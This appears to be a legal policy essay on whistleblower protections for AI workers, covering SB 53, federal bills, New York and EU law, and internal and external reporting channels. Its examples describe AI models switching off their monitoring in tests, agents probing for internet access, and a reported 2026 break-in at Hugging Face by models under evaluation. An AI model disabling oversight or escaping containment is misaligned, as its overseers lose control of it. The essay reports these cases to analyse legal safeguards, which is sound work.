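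Some professionals have a legal duty to report wrongdoing. Doctors and teachers throughout the United States must tell the authorities when they suspect child abuse, and in most states deliberately failing to do so is a crime. Under a rule the SEC adopted after the Enron scandal, a lawyer who represents a listed company before the SEC must report credible evidence of a serious legal violation internally, to the company's chief legal officer or to both that officer and the chief executive. If she doesn't get an appropriate response, she must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. In some circumstances she may also tell the SEC, but she doesn't have to. The SEC can discipline lawyers who break the rule, though it seems to have done so very rarely.

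A right to refuse lets workers decline dangerous work without losing their jobs. Many such rights cover only danger to the workers themselves, which wouldn't help an engineer who is worried about the public. American truck drivers have a broader right. They may refuse to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition could seriously injure them or someone else, provided they have asked their employer to fix it and the employer hasn't. Licensed engineers sometimes have a duty to refuse. In Missouri, an engineer commits a misdemeanour by sealing plans that she neither prepared nor personally supervised.

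A duty to report would give Joan some protection, because she could tell her manager she had no choice. But every evaluator who knew about the 11 trials and had read the published report could be punished for staying silent, and nervous staff might report trivial things to protect themselves. In the US, where many professionals must report suspected child abuse, child-protection agencies receive more than four million reports a year and screen out about half without a full response.

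For AI companies, the securities lawyers' rule looks like the safest one to copy first. It would bring a bad test result to the directors without sending secrets outside the company, and the directors couldn't say that nobody had told them. It would achieve little if they already knew and wanted to go ahead. A right to refuse would help an engineer whose manager tells her to continue training a model after an alarming test, but it would have done less for Joan, whose part in the release was already over. Neither rule would be worth much without legal protection against retaliation.

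### Proposals to license AI engineers

Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, has made the most detailed case for turning AI engineering into a licensed profession. Under her proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. A federal board would set entry requirements, define the profession's scope and work with professional associations on technical and ethical standards. Disciplinary tribunals could fine engineers or take away their licences, and injured people could sue them for malpractice. She also borrows the seal from construction, which would make whoever gave final approval responsible for every part of the work, from choosing the data to attacking the model to find weaknesses.

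She thinks this would strengthen engineers against their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them badly. Similarly, if the profession decided that publishing highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta couldn't order its licensed engineers to do it. This is a duty to refuse, and it might work better than a right to refuse, because a manager who fired one engineer for refusing would have to find another willing to risk her licence.

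Sharma's main example is a batch of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 that developers rushed out in 2020. A review she cites found none of 62 models fit for clinical use, often because of basic errors in training or testing. An examination and minimum standards could plausibly prevent such errors.

Sharma's plan suits frontier AI less well. It exempts research laboratories and open-source communities because, in her view, they aren't building systems for the public. An engineer working on a powerful model that a company uses only internally might therefore not need a licence, although employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have described such models as hard to contain. Sharma also lets the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering, so Joan might not need a licence either.

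According to Fordham, a witness mentioned the proposal at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. NSPE similarly wants people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. It represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in whether licensing is extended.

Sharma presents her plan as a Hippocratic oath for AI, and a Lawfare article making the same case calls the oath "an ideal to aspire to". Canadian engineers have taken an oath since 1925, at a private ceremony where each receives an iron ring. The oath may well influence them, but the provincial associations' power to discipline them comes from statute.

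Other recent proposals would license the technology rather than the people who build it. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a plan to license medical AI systems much as states license doctors and nurses. In Washington, the debate in 2026 has been about frontier models, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticises a government framework for them as "voluntary" in name only.

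### Could a licence work for AI?

Many people doubt that AI engineering has a settled body of knowledge that a licensing board could test. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 for roughly this reason. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid the worst practices before it agrees on the best ones.

The Hyatt case partly supports her, because Kansas City's building code specified how strong a connection had to be, while no AI standard specifies how often in 200 trials a model may switch off its monitoring. But Duncan and Gillum also lost their licences because they vouched for checks that nobody had done, and a board could already discipline an AI engineer for doing the same.

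Sharma's malpractice rule is harder to defend. She wants courts to judge AI engineers by their profession's customary practice, partly to protect careful engineers from hostile juries. But AI engineering is a young field with some bad habits, and the rule would also protect careless engineers who follow them. The Missouri court refused to accept custom as an excuse.

Companies might also move the work abroad. A state can require a licensed engineer for any hotel built there, but a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. Sharma's federal licence would stop companies from choosing a lenient state, but they could still choose a lenient country. Congress could also require a licensed engineer's signature on any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. That still wouldn't cover a model that a foreign company kept for its own use.

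Sharma recognises that incumbents could use licensing to restrict entry to the profession. She notes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to keep competitors out. She would give the AI board as many outsiders as practising engineers, and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards and police anticompetitive rules. This might keep the entry requirements reasonable, but a handful of companies employ most of the people who know how to train the largest models, so the experts on the board would often be judging their own colleagues or their rivals' staff.

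The newest difficulty is that AI systems now do much of the professional work. According to *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), licences certify human judgement because judgement was scarce, and AI is making it plentiful. Licensing rules also have no way to define what a licence means when AI produced the substance of the work.

One common reply is that a person must still answer for the result. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds this view throughout the research it reviews, which describes engineers increasingly setting goals, constraining AI agents and checking their output. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) agrees that AI tools can't be moral or legal agents, and calls on Brazil's engineering councils to help produce guidelines and codes of conduct for engineers who use these tools.

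The engineer who signs should therefore answer for the work, but that doesn't ensure she can do the job properly. Missouri allowed Gillum to have someone else draw the Hyatt's plans but required him to supervise that person. An engineer who signs for thousands of lines of AI-written code a day may be unable to supervise it properly, and her seal could become a formality.

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* suggests some alternatives. One is a credential that makes its holder strictly liable for any AI-produced work she signs. Employers or insurers would probably cover the losses, as they often do for executives. Another is to certify the process by which people and AI produce the work. A licensed engineer could sign a safety report to confirm that the company ran the listed tests, that someone other than the model under test checked the results, and that the report omits no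 bad results. She could verify this whether people or AI wrote the code, and only a few people at each company would need the licence.

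## Which AI workers and which warnings the law protects

An engineer who refuses to sign a misleading safety report, or who tells an official about one, needs protection from her employer, but each whistleblower law protects only certain people and certain kinds of warning. A worker can lose her job for a correct warning if she is outside the protected group or if the law doesn't list the danger she described.

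The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a useful test of these limits. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw during an evaluation of hacking ability, and ask whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand.

The question is harder if that person is a contractor. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI hires Luis, a self-employed security specialist, to help run the tests. In June he finds logs that show the agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) probing for a way onto the internet. He warns his manager that the agents could break out, and then warns a public official. OpenAI ends his contract.

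### The staff SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its special protection to a "covered employee". This is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents here:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
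- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed for this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Joan almost certainly qualifies, because her team's job is to find out whether a model will switch off its monitoring. An engineer who protects the weights from theft probably qualifies too. LawAI points out that the definition could cover everybody with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. LawAI guesses that it covers most staff whose work relates to safety.

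One argument for protecting only a narrow group is that people who assess these risks for a living will send better-informed reports. But a narrow group may leave out the engineers who monitor training runs, since their job description may not include noticing danger. A worker also has to decide whether to speak up without knowing which reading of the law a court would accept.

Luis has a more basic problem, since he isn't an employee. The bill originally covered contractors, but amendments dated 5 September 2025, about a week before the final vote, removed them. The Assembly's privacy committee noted at the time that this left out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

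He might still argue that OpenAI has wrongly labelled him a contractor. California's Labor Code presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee. A company that says otherwise must generally prove that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade of the same kind. Testing models looks very much like part of OpenAI's usual business. LawAI also thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are employees. However, the Code has exceptions for some professionals and for dealings between businesses, and Luis couldn't know in June whether he counted as an employee.

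### What a covered employee can report

SB 53 protects covered employees who report either a violation of its transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Protection for the second kind of report was new in California because it applies even if nobody has broken a law.

The test is hard to meet, though. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must reach the Act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The worker doesn't have to prove any of this, but she needs reasonable cause to believe it.

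Luis's warning fits the last two routes well, since he fears that agents will escape and then hack. The difficulty is the size of the harm, because a break-in at one company doesn't normally cost a billion dollars. He could point to NotPetya, malicious code that Russian military hackers released in 2017, which spread round the world and did about $10 billion of damage by one American official's estimate. But he would then be arguing about what the agents might do several steps after escaping, and OpenAI's lawyers would call that speculation.

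LawAI expects the threshold to discourage reporting, because it is so hard to calculate what a new kind of system might do. Oddly, an employee who expects 49 deaths, or hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, has no protection under this part of the Act. It also excludes cyberattacks of any size if a human directs the model throughout, although this kind of criminal use is among the main risks that companies test for.

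Joan can more easily report that her company broke the Act's ban on misleading statements, since she wouldn't have to predict that anybody will die. She would keep her protection even if a court later decided that the statement was reasonable, as long as she had reasonable cause to think otherwise when she reported it. Staff can also report that a company failed to disclose a critical safety incident, left required information out of its safety report or didn't follow its own published safety framework.

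That last violation may be the most useful. Companies used to be able to break their own safety policies legally in most cases, and the expert group that advised California's governor before the bill used this example to argue for wider protection. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's framework had promised to keep agents it was testing off the internet, an employee who saw that they could get out would have had a violation to report, without having to estimate the damage. But companies write these frameworks themselves and can make their promises vague enough to be hard to break.

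### What California's general law adds

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is much older than SB 53 and protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves it, including for staff who aren't covered employees. A lawyer or a training engineer at Joan's company who spotted the missing trials could therefore report them too.

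The older law protects more people than the newer one, but it doesn't cover more kinds of warning. It protects nobody who reports a danger that is legal and, like the newer law, it excludes contractors. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected if she reports that her company has misdescribed a danger, but not if the company describes the same danger accurately, carries on, and she reports that.

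### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer that pays them, with no minimum computing power or revenue. Its definition of artificial intelligence is also very broad, though it excludes common products that contain some AI, such as word processors. The bill would clearly cover Luis, as well as a contractor who worked on medical software.

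The bill would protect a worker who reports a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief is enough, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond, which no other federal whistleblower law contains. Under that wording, a worker might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

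I think the wording also causes a problem for someone like Luis. When he first tells his manager that the agents could get out, OpenAI hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so on a literal reading there is no failure for him to report. A court would probably avoid that perverse result, but he might have to go through a lawsuit to find out. Perhaps the drafters wanted to stop workers from reporting dangers that a company was already fixing. If so, a duty to tell the employer first, with an exception for emergencies, would do that more simply.

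He might do better to describe the problem as a security lapse, because that category requires neither a danger nor a failed response. A gap that lets an agent out could also let someone in to steal the model. But his logs show agents looking for internet access and nobody trying to take the model, so the argument would be weak unless the agents could also have copied their own weights.

The bill would help Joan less than one might expect, because the only legal violations it covers are federal, and the rule her company probably broke is Californian. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose adding state laws on AI. As the bill stands, she would have to argue that her company was ignoring a substantial and specific danger, which is harder than showing that a sentence was misleading.

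Gitau and colleagues also conclude that the bill leaves out researchers at external evaluators. These organisations often test a model under a partnership with the developer, so their researchers are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. I think the gap is somewhat smaller. The bill doesn't require the danger to be at the worker's own employer, so an evaluator couldn't fire a researcher for reporting what she saw at OpenAI. But OpenAI could stop working with the evaluator, and her managers might fear that more than a lawsuit from her.

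Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that Congress should settle such questions in the text of the law. The Act, which also protects staff who report fraud at listed companies, did not at first make clear whether it covered employees of subsidiaries. Gitau and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written that provision, complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

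The Senate sent the Grassley bill to a committee on the day it was introduced, and Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), showed no further action in the following year. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill for 2027. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators often attach unrelated proposals to it.

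Negotiators released the final text on 8 December. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), it combines the version the committee approved on 16 June with the one the House passed on 22 July. An amendment offered on the Senate floor was not automatically part of either version, so it could reach the final text only if the negotiators added it. They were able to include other subjects, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has whole divisions on forests and water projects. The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers.

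The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of a much wider federal AI law, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues count it as progress only "to an extent" and call the Grassley bill the strongest proposal, mainly because it would let workers report a danger without having to find a violation. A general federal law could also weaken protection if it displaced the duties in SB 53, because Californian staff could no longer report violations of those duties.

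Since 2013, federal law has protected employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This may already help some AI workers, because several frontier developers have held government contracts. But Congress was thinking of people who build ships or run clinics with public money, and a court might expect the danger to relate to the contract.

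### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, has protected individual contractors as well as employees since January 2022. It protects them when they report anything their employer does that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The previous version required an actual violation that also created such a danger, so a worker who honestly misread a regulation could lose her case however dangerous the practice was. LawAI notes that under the present law a significant danger to a single person can be enough.

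The same words could still leave Luis unprotected, because the danger must be to health or safety. In 1990, New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing didn't qualify, even though the employer provided social services. If Luis predicted only stolen data and a large repair bill at another technology company, OpenAI could argue that his warning didn't qualify either. He would be wise to explain who might get hurt, for example if the agents reached a hospital's network.

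He would also need to work in New York. OpenAI has an office there, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. From January 2027, staff in New York will also be able to report violations of the RAISE Act.

### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more kinds of people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a worker's report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, and LawAI thinks this could discourage reports in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

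The Directive protects workers only when they report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Workers may report a reasonable suspicion, or a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. Conduct that is technically legal also counts as a breach if it defeats the purpose of the rules.

In practice this may come close to protecting warnings about danger. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to keep the models secure. A company that knows its agents can escape and does nothing may well be breaching those duties. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires companies to describe what they do. When the law demands more of companies, fewer dangers remain legal, so workers have less need for a separate right to warn about them.

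The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but Article 87 has applied only since 2 August 2026. For a year, workers who saw breaches of those duties did not have the matching protection. A warning from Luis in June 2026 would have come about two months too early for Article 87, but the Directive already covered the security of networks and personal data, and his warning might have qualified on one of those grounds.

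Someone who gives the same warning today faces two other obstacles. First, the AI Act generally excludes models that a company uses only for research and testing before release, although the Commission considers that a provider's duties begin when it starts the main training run. Second, each country implements the Directive through its own employment law, which a contractor in Dublin or Paris can rely on in a local court but one in San Francisco who writes to Brussels probably can't.

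### Should the law protect warnings about legal dangers?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Legislators usually ban a dangerous practice after it has hurt someone. When a technology changes every few months, workers who are protected only for reporting violations will often be unprotected if they warn of a danger before it causes harm.

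There is also a practical argument against making Luis's protection depend on naming a statute that OpenAI is breaking. He knows a lot about network security but perhaps nothing about the Labor Code, so he would need a lawyer before he could safely tell anyone what he has seen. The tests may start on Monday, which could be too soon for him to get advice.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed this part of SB 53. They argued that existing law is clear because it protects reports of illegal acts, whereas researchers trying new things may disagree strongly about what is risky. They called terms such as "specific and substantial danger" "inherently subjective". Anthropic, however, supported the bill and cited its coverage of both violations and substantial dangers as one of its merits.

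The trade groups weakened their case by claiming that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects people who report dangers to public health, when it protects people who report fraud and breaches of securities rules. It isn't very clear which acts are illegal, either. To know whether her company has violated SB 53, Joan must judge whether a statement was materially misleading and whether it was reasonable under the circumstances.

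Still, they have a serious point, and a stronger one for AI than for most industries. Many capable researchers believe that all work on frontier models endangers humanity. If the law protected every sincere fear, one of them could send officials confidential details of each new model and claim protection. Officials with few technical staff would have to read it all, and a false alarm might delay a useful product or spread information that helps hackers. Other workers could raise a vague alarm because they expected to be fired anyway.

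American courts have dealt with this problem for decades, because federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger". Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe. The best-known case concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, who told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers. She said that patrols on a busy parkway near Washington had been halved and that accidents there had increased. The government removed her from her job.

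In 2008 the appeals court that hears such cases said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't count. In 2010 the court ruled largely in Chambers's favour, even though sending out fewer patrols had broken no law, and she got her job back the following year. In an earlier case, though, the same court rejected a prison psychologist's complaint about arrangements for suicidal inmates as too speculative.

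A government employee's belief must also be one that a disinterested observer could reasonably hold, given the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out. This standard protects honest mistakes but not fears without evidence.

By these standards, a researcher who writes that advanced AI may one day escape human control has described a grave harm but not a specific danger, because she can't give a time or a mechanism. Luis has logs of agents looking for an exit from a particular environment, and the tests are about to run. The danger he describes is more likely, closer and much easier to check, so he should qualify for protection even though the harm he predicts is far smaller.

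Judges would find some AI warnings much harder to assess than this. Disinterested experts might split evenly over Joan's 11 trials, whereas a disinterested observer can tell whether a road has enough patrols. The fair rule would protect Joan whenever a competent evaluator could share her view, even if most wouldn't. No court has yet had to decide such a case.

A mistaken report also does less harm than the trade groups suggest. Legal protection only prevents the company from punishing the person who gave the warning, and doesn't oblige it to stop anything. Nearly all of these laws also favour reports to managers or officials over reports to the press. California could reasonably keep the words "specific and substantial danger" and drop the thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars. The word "specific" already excludes most of the alarms that worry companies, without requiring an engineer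 to estimate casualties.

### Luis's warning under each law

The table assumes that Luis works where each law applies, has good reason for his belief and warns a recipient the law accepts.

| Law | Does it cover a contractor? | Does it cover his warning? | Protection in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, unless a court treats him as an employee responsible for these risks | Only if he reasonably expected a catastrophe or reported a violation of the Act | Probably none |
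| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | Only if he reported a violation, such as a broken promise in OpenAI's framework | Probably none |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Probably, but OpenAI could argue that it had responded properly | None; still a bill |
| Defence bill amendment | Yes | As above | None; still a proposal |
| Great American AI Act | Depends on the final wording | More likely if he reported a violation | None; still a draft |
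| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes, if he showed a danger to health or safety | Fairly good |
| EU Directive and AI Act, Article 87 | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI was likely to breach the AI Act | None under Article 87 before 2 August; perhaps some under network-security rules |

Luis would have had the best protection if he had worked in OpenAI's New York office. If he had been on its safety staff in San Francisco, he would have counted as a covered employee, and his case would have depended on whether escaped agents could cause a billion dollars in damage.

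## Where a warning can be taken and what happens to it

Whistleblower law limits what a company can do to someone who gives a warning, but it doesn't require anyone to act on it. Luis wants OpenAI to secure its tests before they start, and Joan has three days before her company releases the model. Whether either succeeds depends largely on whom they tell.

### Inside the company

Most people tell their employer first. According to *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally.

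SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to give covered employees an anonymous way to report a good-faith belief that the company has broken the Act or is creating a catastrophic danger. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, explains that the company must update the employee every month and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Employers must also send staff a written notice of their rights each year, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

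The quarterly briefing is probably the most useful part, because it tells the directors about the reports. But it comes too late for Joan. If she reports the omission on the evening she notices it, her first update might arrive nearly a month after the release, and the directors might not hear about it until August.

She may not stay anonymous either. Only a few people know about the 11 trials, and LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify whoever reported them. (British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays for trying to identify a whistleblower.) A worker can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but if the company finds out who she is and fires her, she can sue only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI adds that the Act requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't define it, so a company could put its own lawyers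 in charge, or an executive who made the decision in question.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed published policy. It covers contractors, so Luis could use the company's Integrity Line, which lets the compliance team question anonymous reporters without learning who they are. OpenAI promises not to retaliate and tells staff they may go to outside authorities without notifying the company.

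OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. Breaking the law, or deliberately breaking a company policy on AI safety, counts as misconduct. For misconduct reports, investigators gather documents, interview the people involved and decide whether there was a violation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. An "AI safety concern" gets a lighter review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may take the concern to senior leaders or a board committee.

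That is a sensible way to handle disagreements between experts, but it would do little for Luis if the right people had read his logs and still wanted to run the tests. OpenAI also lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, although SB 53 can make it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. Someone reporting such a breach would be wise to call it a violation of the law.

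AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI made about an earlier version of the policy. In the new version, OpenAI doesn't promise SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly briefings, though it may provide them in practice. AIWI also warns that workers usually can't enforce a company's promise not to retaliate unless the company has explicitly made it binding. Luis, who has little protection under Californian law, would be relying on such a promise.

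Other companies have published less. In December 2025 Anthropic released a whistleblowing policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the whistleblowing policy as partial. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. In answers printed in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes figures on the reports it receives or their outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these channels works.

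Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know of their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire", and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on whistleblowing. People who talk to a whistleblower group may trust their employers less than their colleagues do, so these interviews can't show how common such fears are. AIWI and Coventry University have since invited staff at six companies to take a fuller anonymous survey.

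Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting helps companies. In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms and found that firms with more reports tended to pay less in government fines and face fewer major lawsuits. The reports may let managers fix problems early, or well-run firms may simply get more reports. AIWI also cites research showing that people who reported internally bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share is roughly what one would expect if nearly everyone tells the employer first, so it isn't necessarily cause for alarm.

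An internal channel is least useful when the leaders already know about the danger. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

### To the government

California's Attorney General is the obvious official for Joan to tell, because only the Attorney General can sue her company under SB 53. The office runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate agency. In Joan's case, it could demand the test record and compare it with the published report. It probably couldn't do so before the release, and SB 53 provides for a fine afterwards but no express power to delay a model's release.

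A report about a danger that breaks no law would probably achieve less. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change anything. The Act doesn't list it as a recipient of reports of catastrophic risk, though staff can report violations to it under California's older law. So an engineer could report a danger correctly and keep her job without the state acting on her report.

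LawAI also says that both offices need specialists who can assess these warnings. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets up a way to certify independent AI evaluators, and the state could perhaps hire some of them. For now, an official who receives Joan's report might have to ask her company what 11 failures in 200 trials mean.

California's hotline law requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. These rules give more protection than LawAI suggests when it says that these routes carry no duty of confidentiality. But neither rule covers how officials must store a file that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards.

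SB 53 also protects reports to "a federal authority" without defining the term. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has people who would understand Joan's trials, but Congress has not given it power to block a release. The SEC accepts anonymous tips and can demand documents and fine companies, but it would need evidence that the company had misled investors. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who tell only their employer, so a worker who wants that protection must also report to the SEC before the employer retaliates.

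LawAI and Luskin doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. OpenAI's policy expressly allows reports to Congress, so the company's promise may protect staff who report there better than the statute does. A congressional committee can subpoena documents and question executives in public, but it can't fine a company or stop a test. Secrets may not be safe with Congress either, because the Constitution protects members from being sued over what they say in debate, even if they reveal something confidential.

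In November 2025 the European Commission opened an encrypted online tool that lets anyone report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the European AI Office. People can write in any official EU language, attach files, follow their case and answer questions without giving their names. Joan could use it because her company also left the 11 trials out of the longer report it filed with the AI Office. EU law probably wouldn't protect her job in California, so her anonymity would matter a great deal.

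The AI Office also has more power than any of the American recipients, since the Commission can demand information from a company and restrict the sale of its models. The AI Act requires providers to reduce severe risks, so officials can act on many dangers that would be lawful in California. But they have limited capacity, as the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

### To people outside government

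An external evaluator could understand Joan's result at once. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that OpenAI said it would match this. An evaluator working inside Joan's company could rerun her test without taking any documents from her. But SB 53 doesn't protect her if she tells an evaluator, and OpenAI has dismissed staff over contact with outsiders. The Act doesn't protect the evaluators either. They may need the company's permission to publish, and they usually want it to invite them back.

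Advisory services can help a worker decide what to do, but they can't investigate. AIWI runs one called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Joan could ask whether a failure rate of about 5% on a test of this kind should worry anyone. She might struggle to describe the test without revealing confidential details, and an expert who knew only the rate could easily be wrong. AIWI also connects people with lawyers who work for free. A lawyer is probably the safest outsider for Joan to talk to, since lawyers must normally keep a client's secrets and can tell her which of the other routes the law protects.

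According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign on internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI hasn't named the company.

A journalist might be the only outsider who could act within Joan's three days. AIWI has collected 16 cases in about a year in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press. In April 2025, for example, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its main models from months to days. AIWI also studied six people who gave their names. It reports that all six tried internal channels first and that each case led to some change at the company. But it chose these cases from more than 70, and people whose warnings had no effect are less likely to become well known.

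Employees who go to the press can also lose their anonymity. California law largely protects journalists from having to name their sources, but a company can search its own records. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and documents, then used it to work out which employees could have seen the information in leaked stories. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who go public, even when the danger is imminent.

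EU law protects a worker who goes public, but only in limited circumstances. She is protected if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. She is also protected if she reasonably believes that going to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or that someone might destroy the evidence. Joan might have trouble relying on imminent danger, because 11 bad trials don't show that the model will hurt anyone soon. She would have a better case if she reported to the AI Office and heard nothing for several months.

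### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity. Two colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views within days.

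Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Suggestions included a special session, a select committee on AI and a compulsory "kill switch". Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, because it drew in members who don't often join debates about AI.

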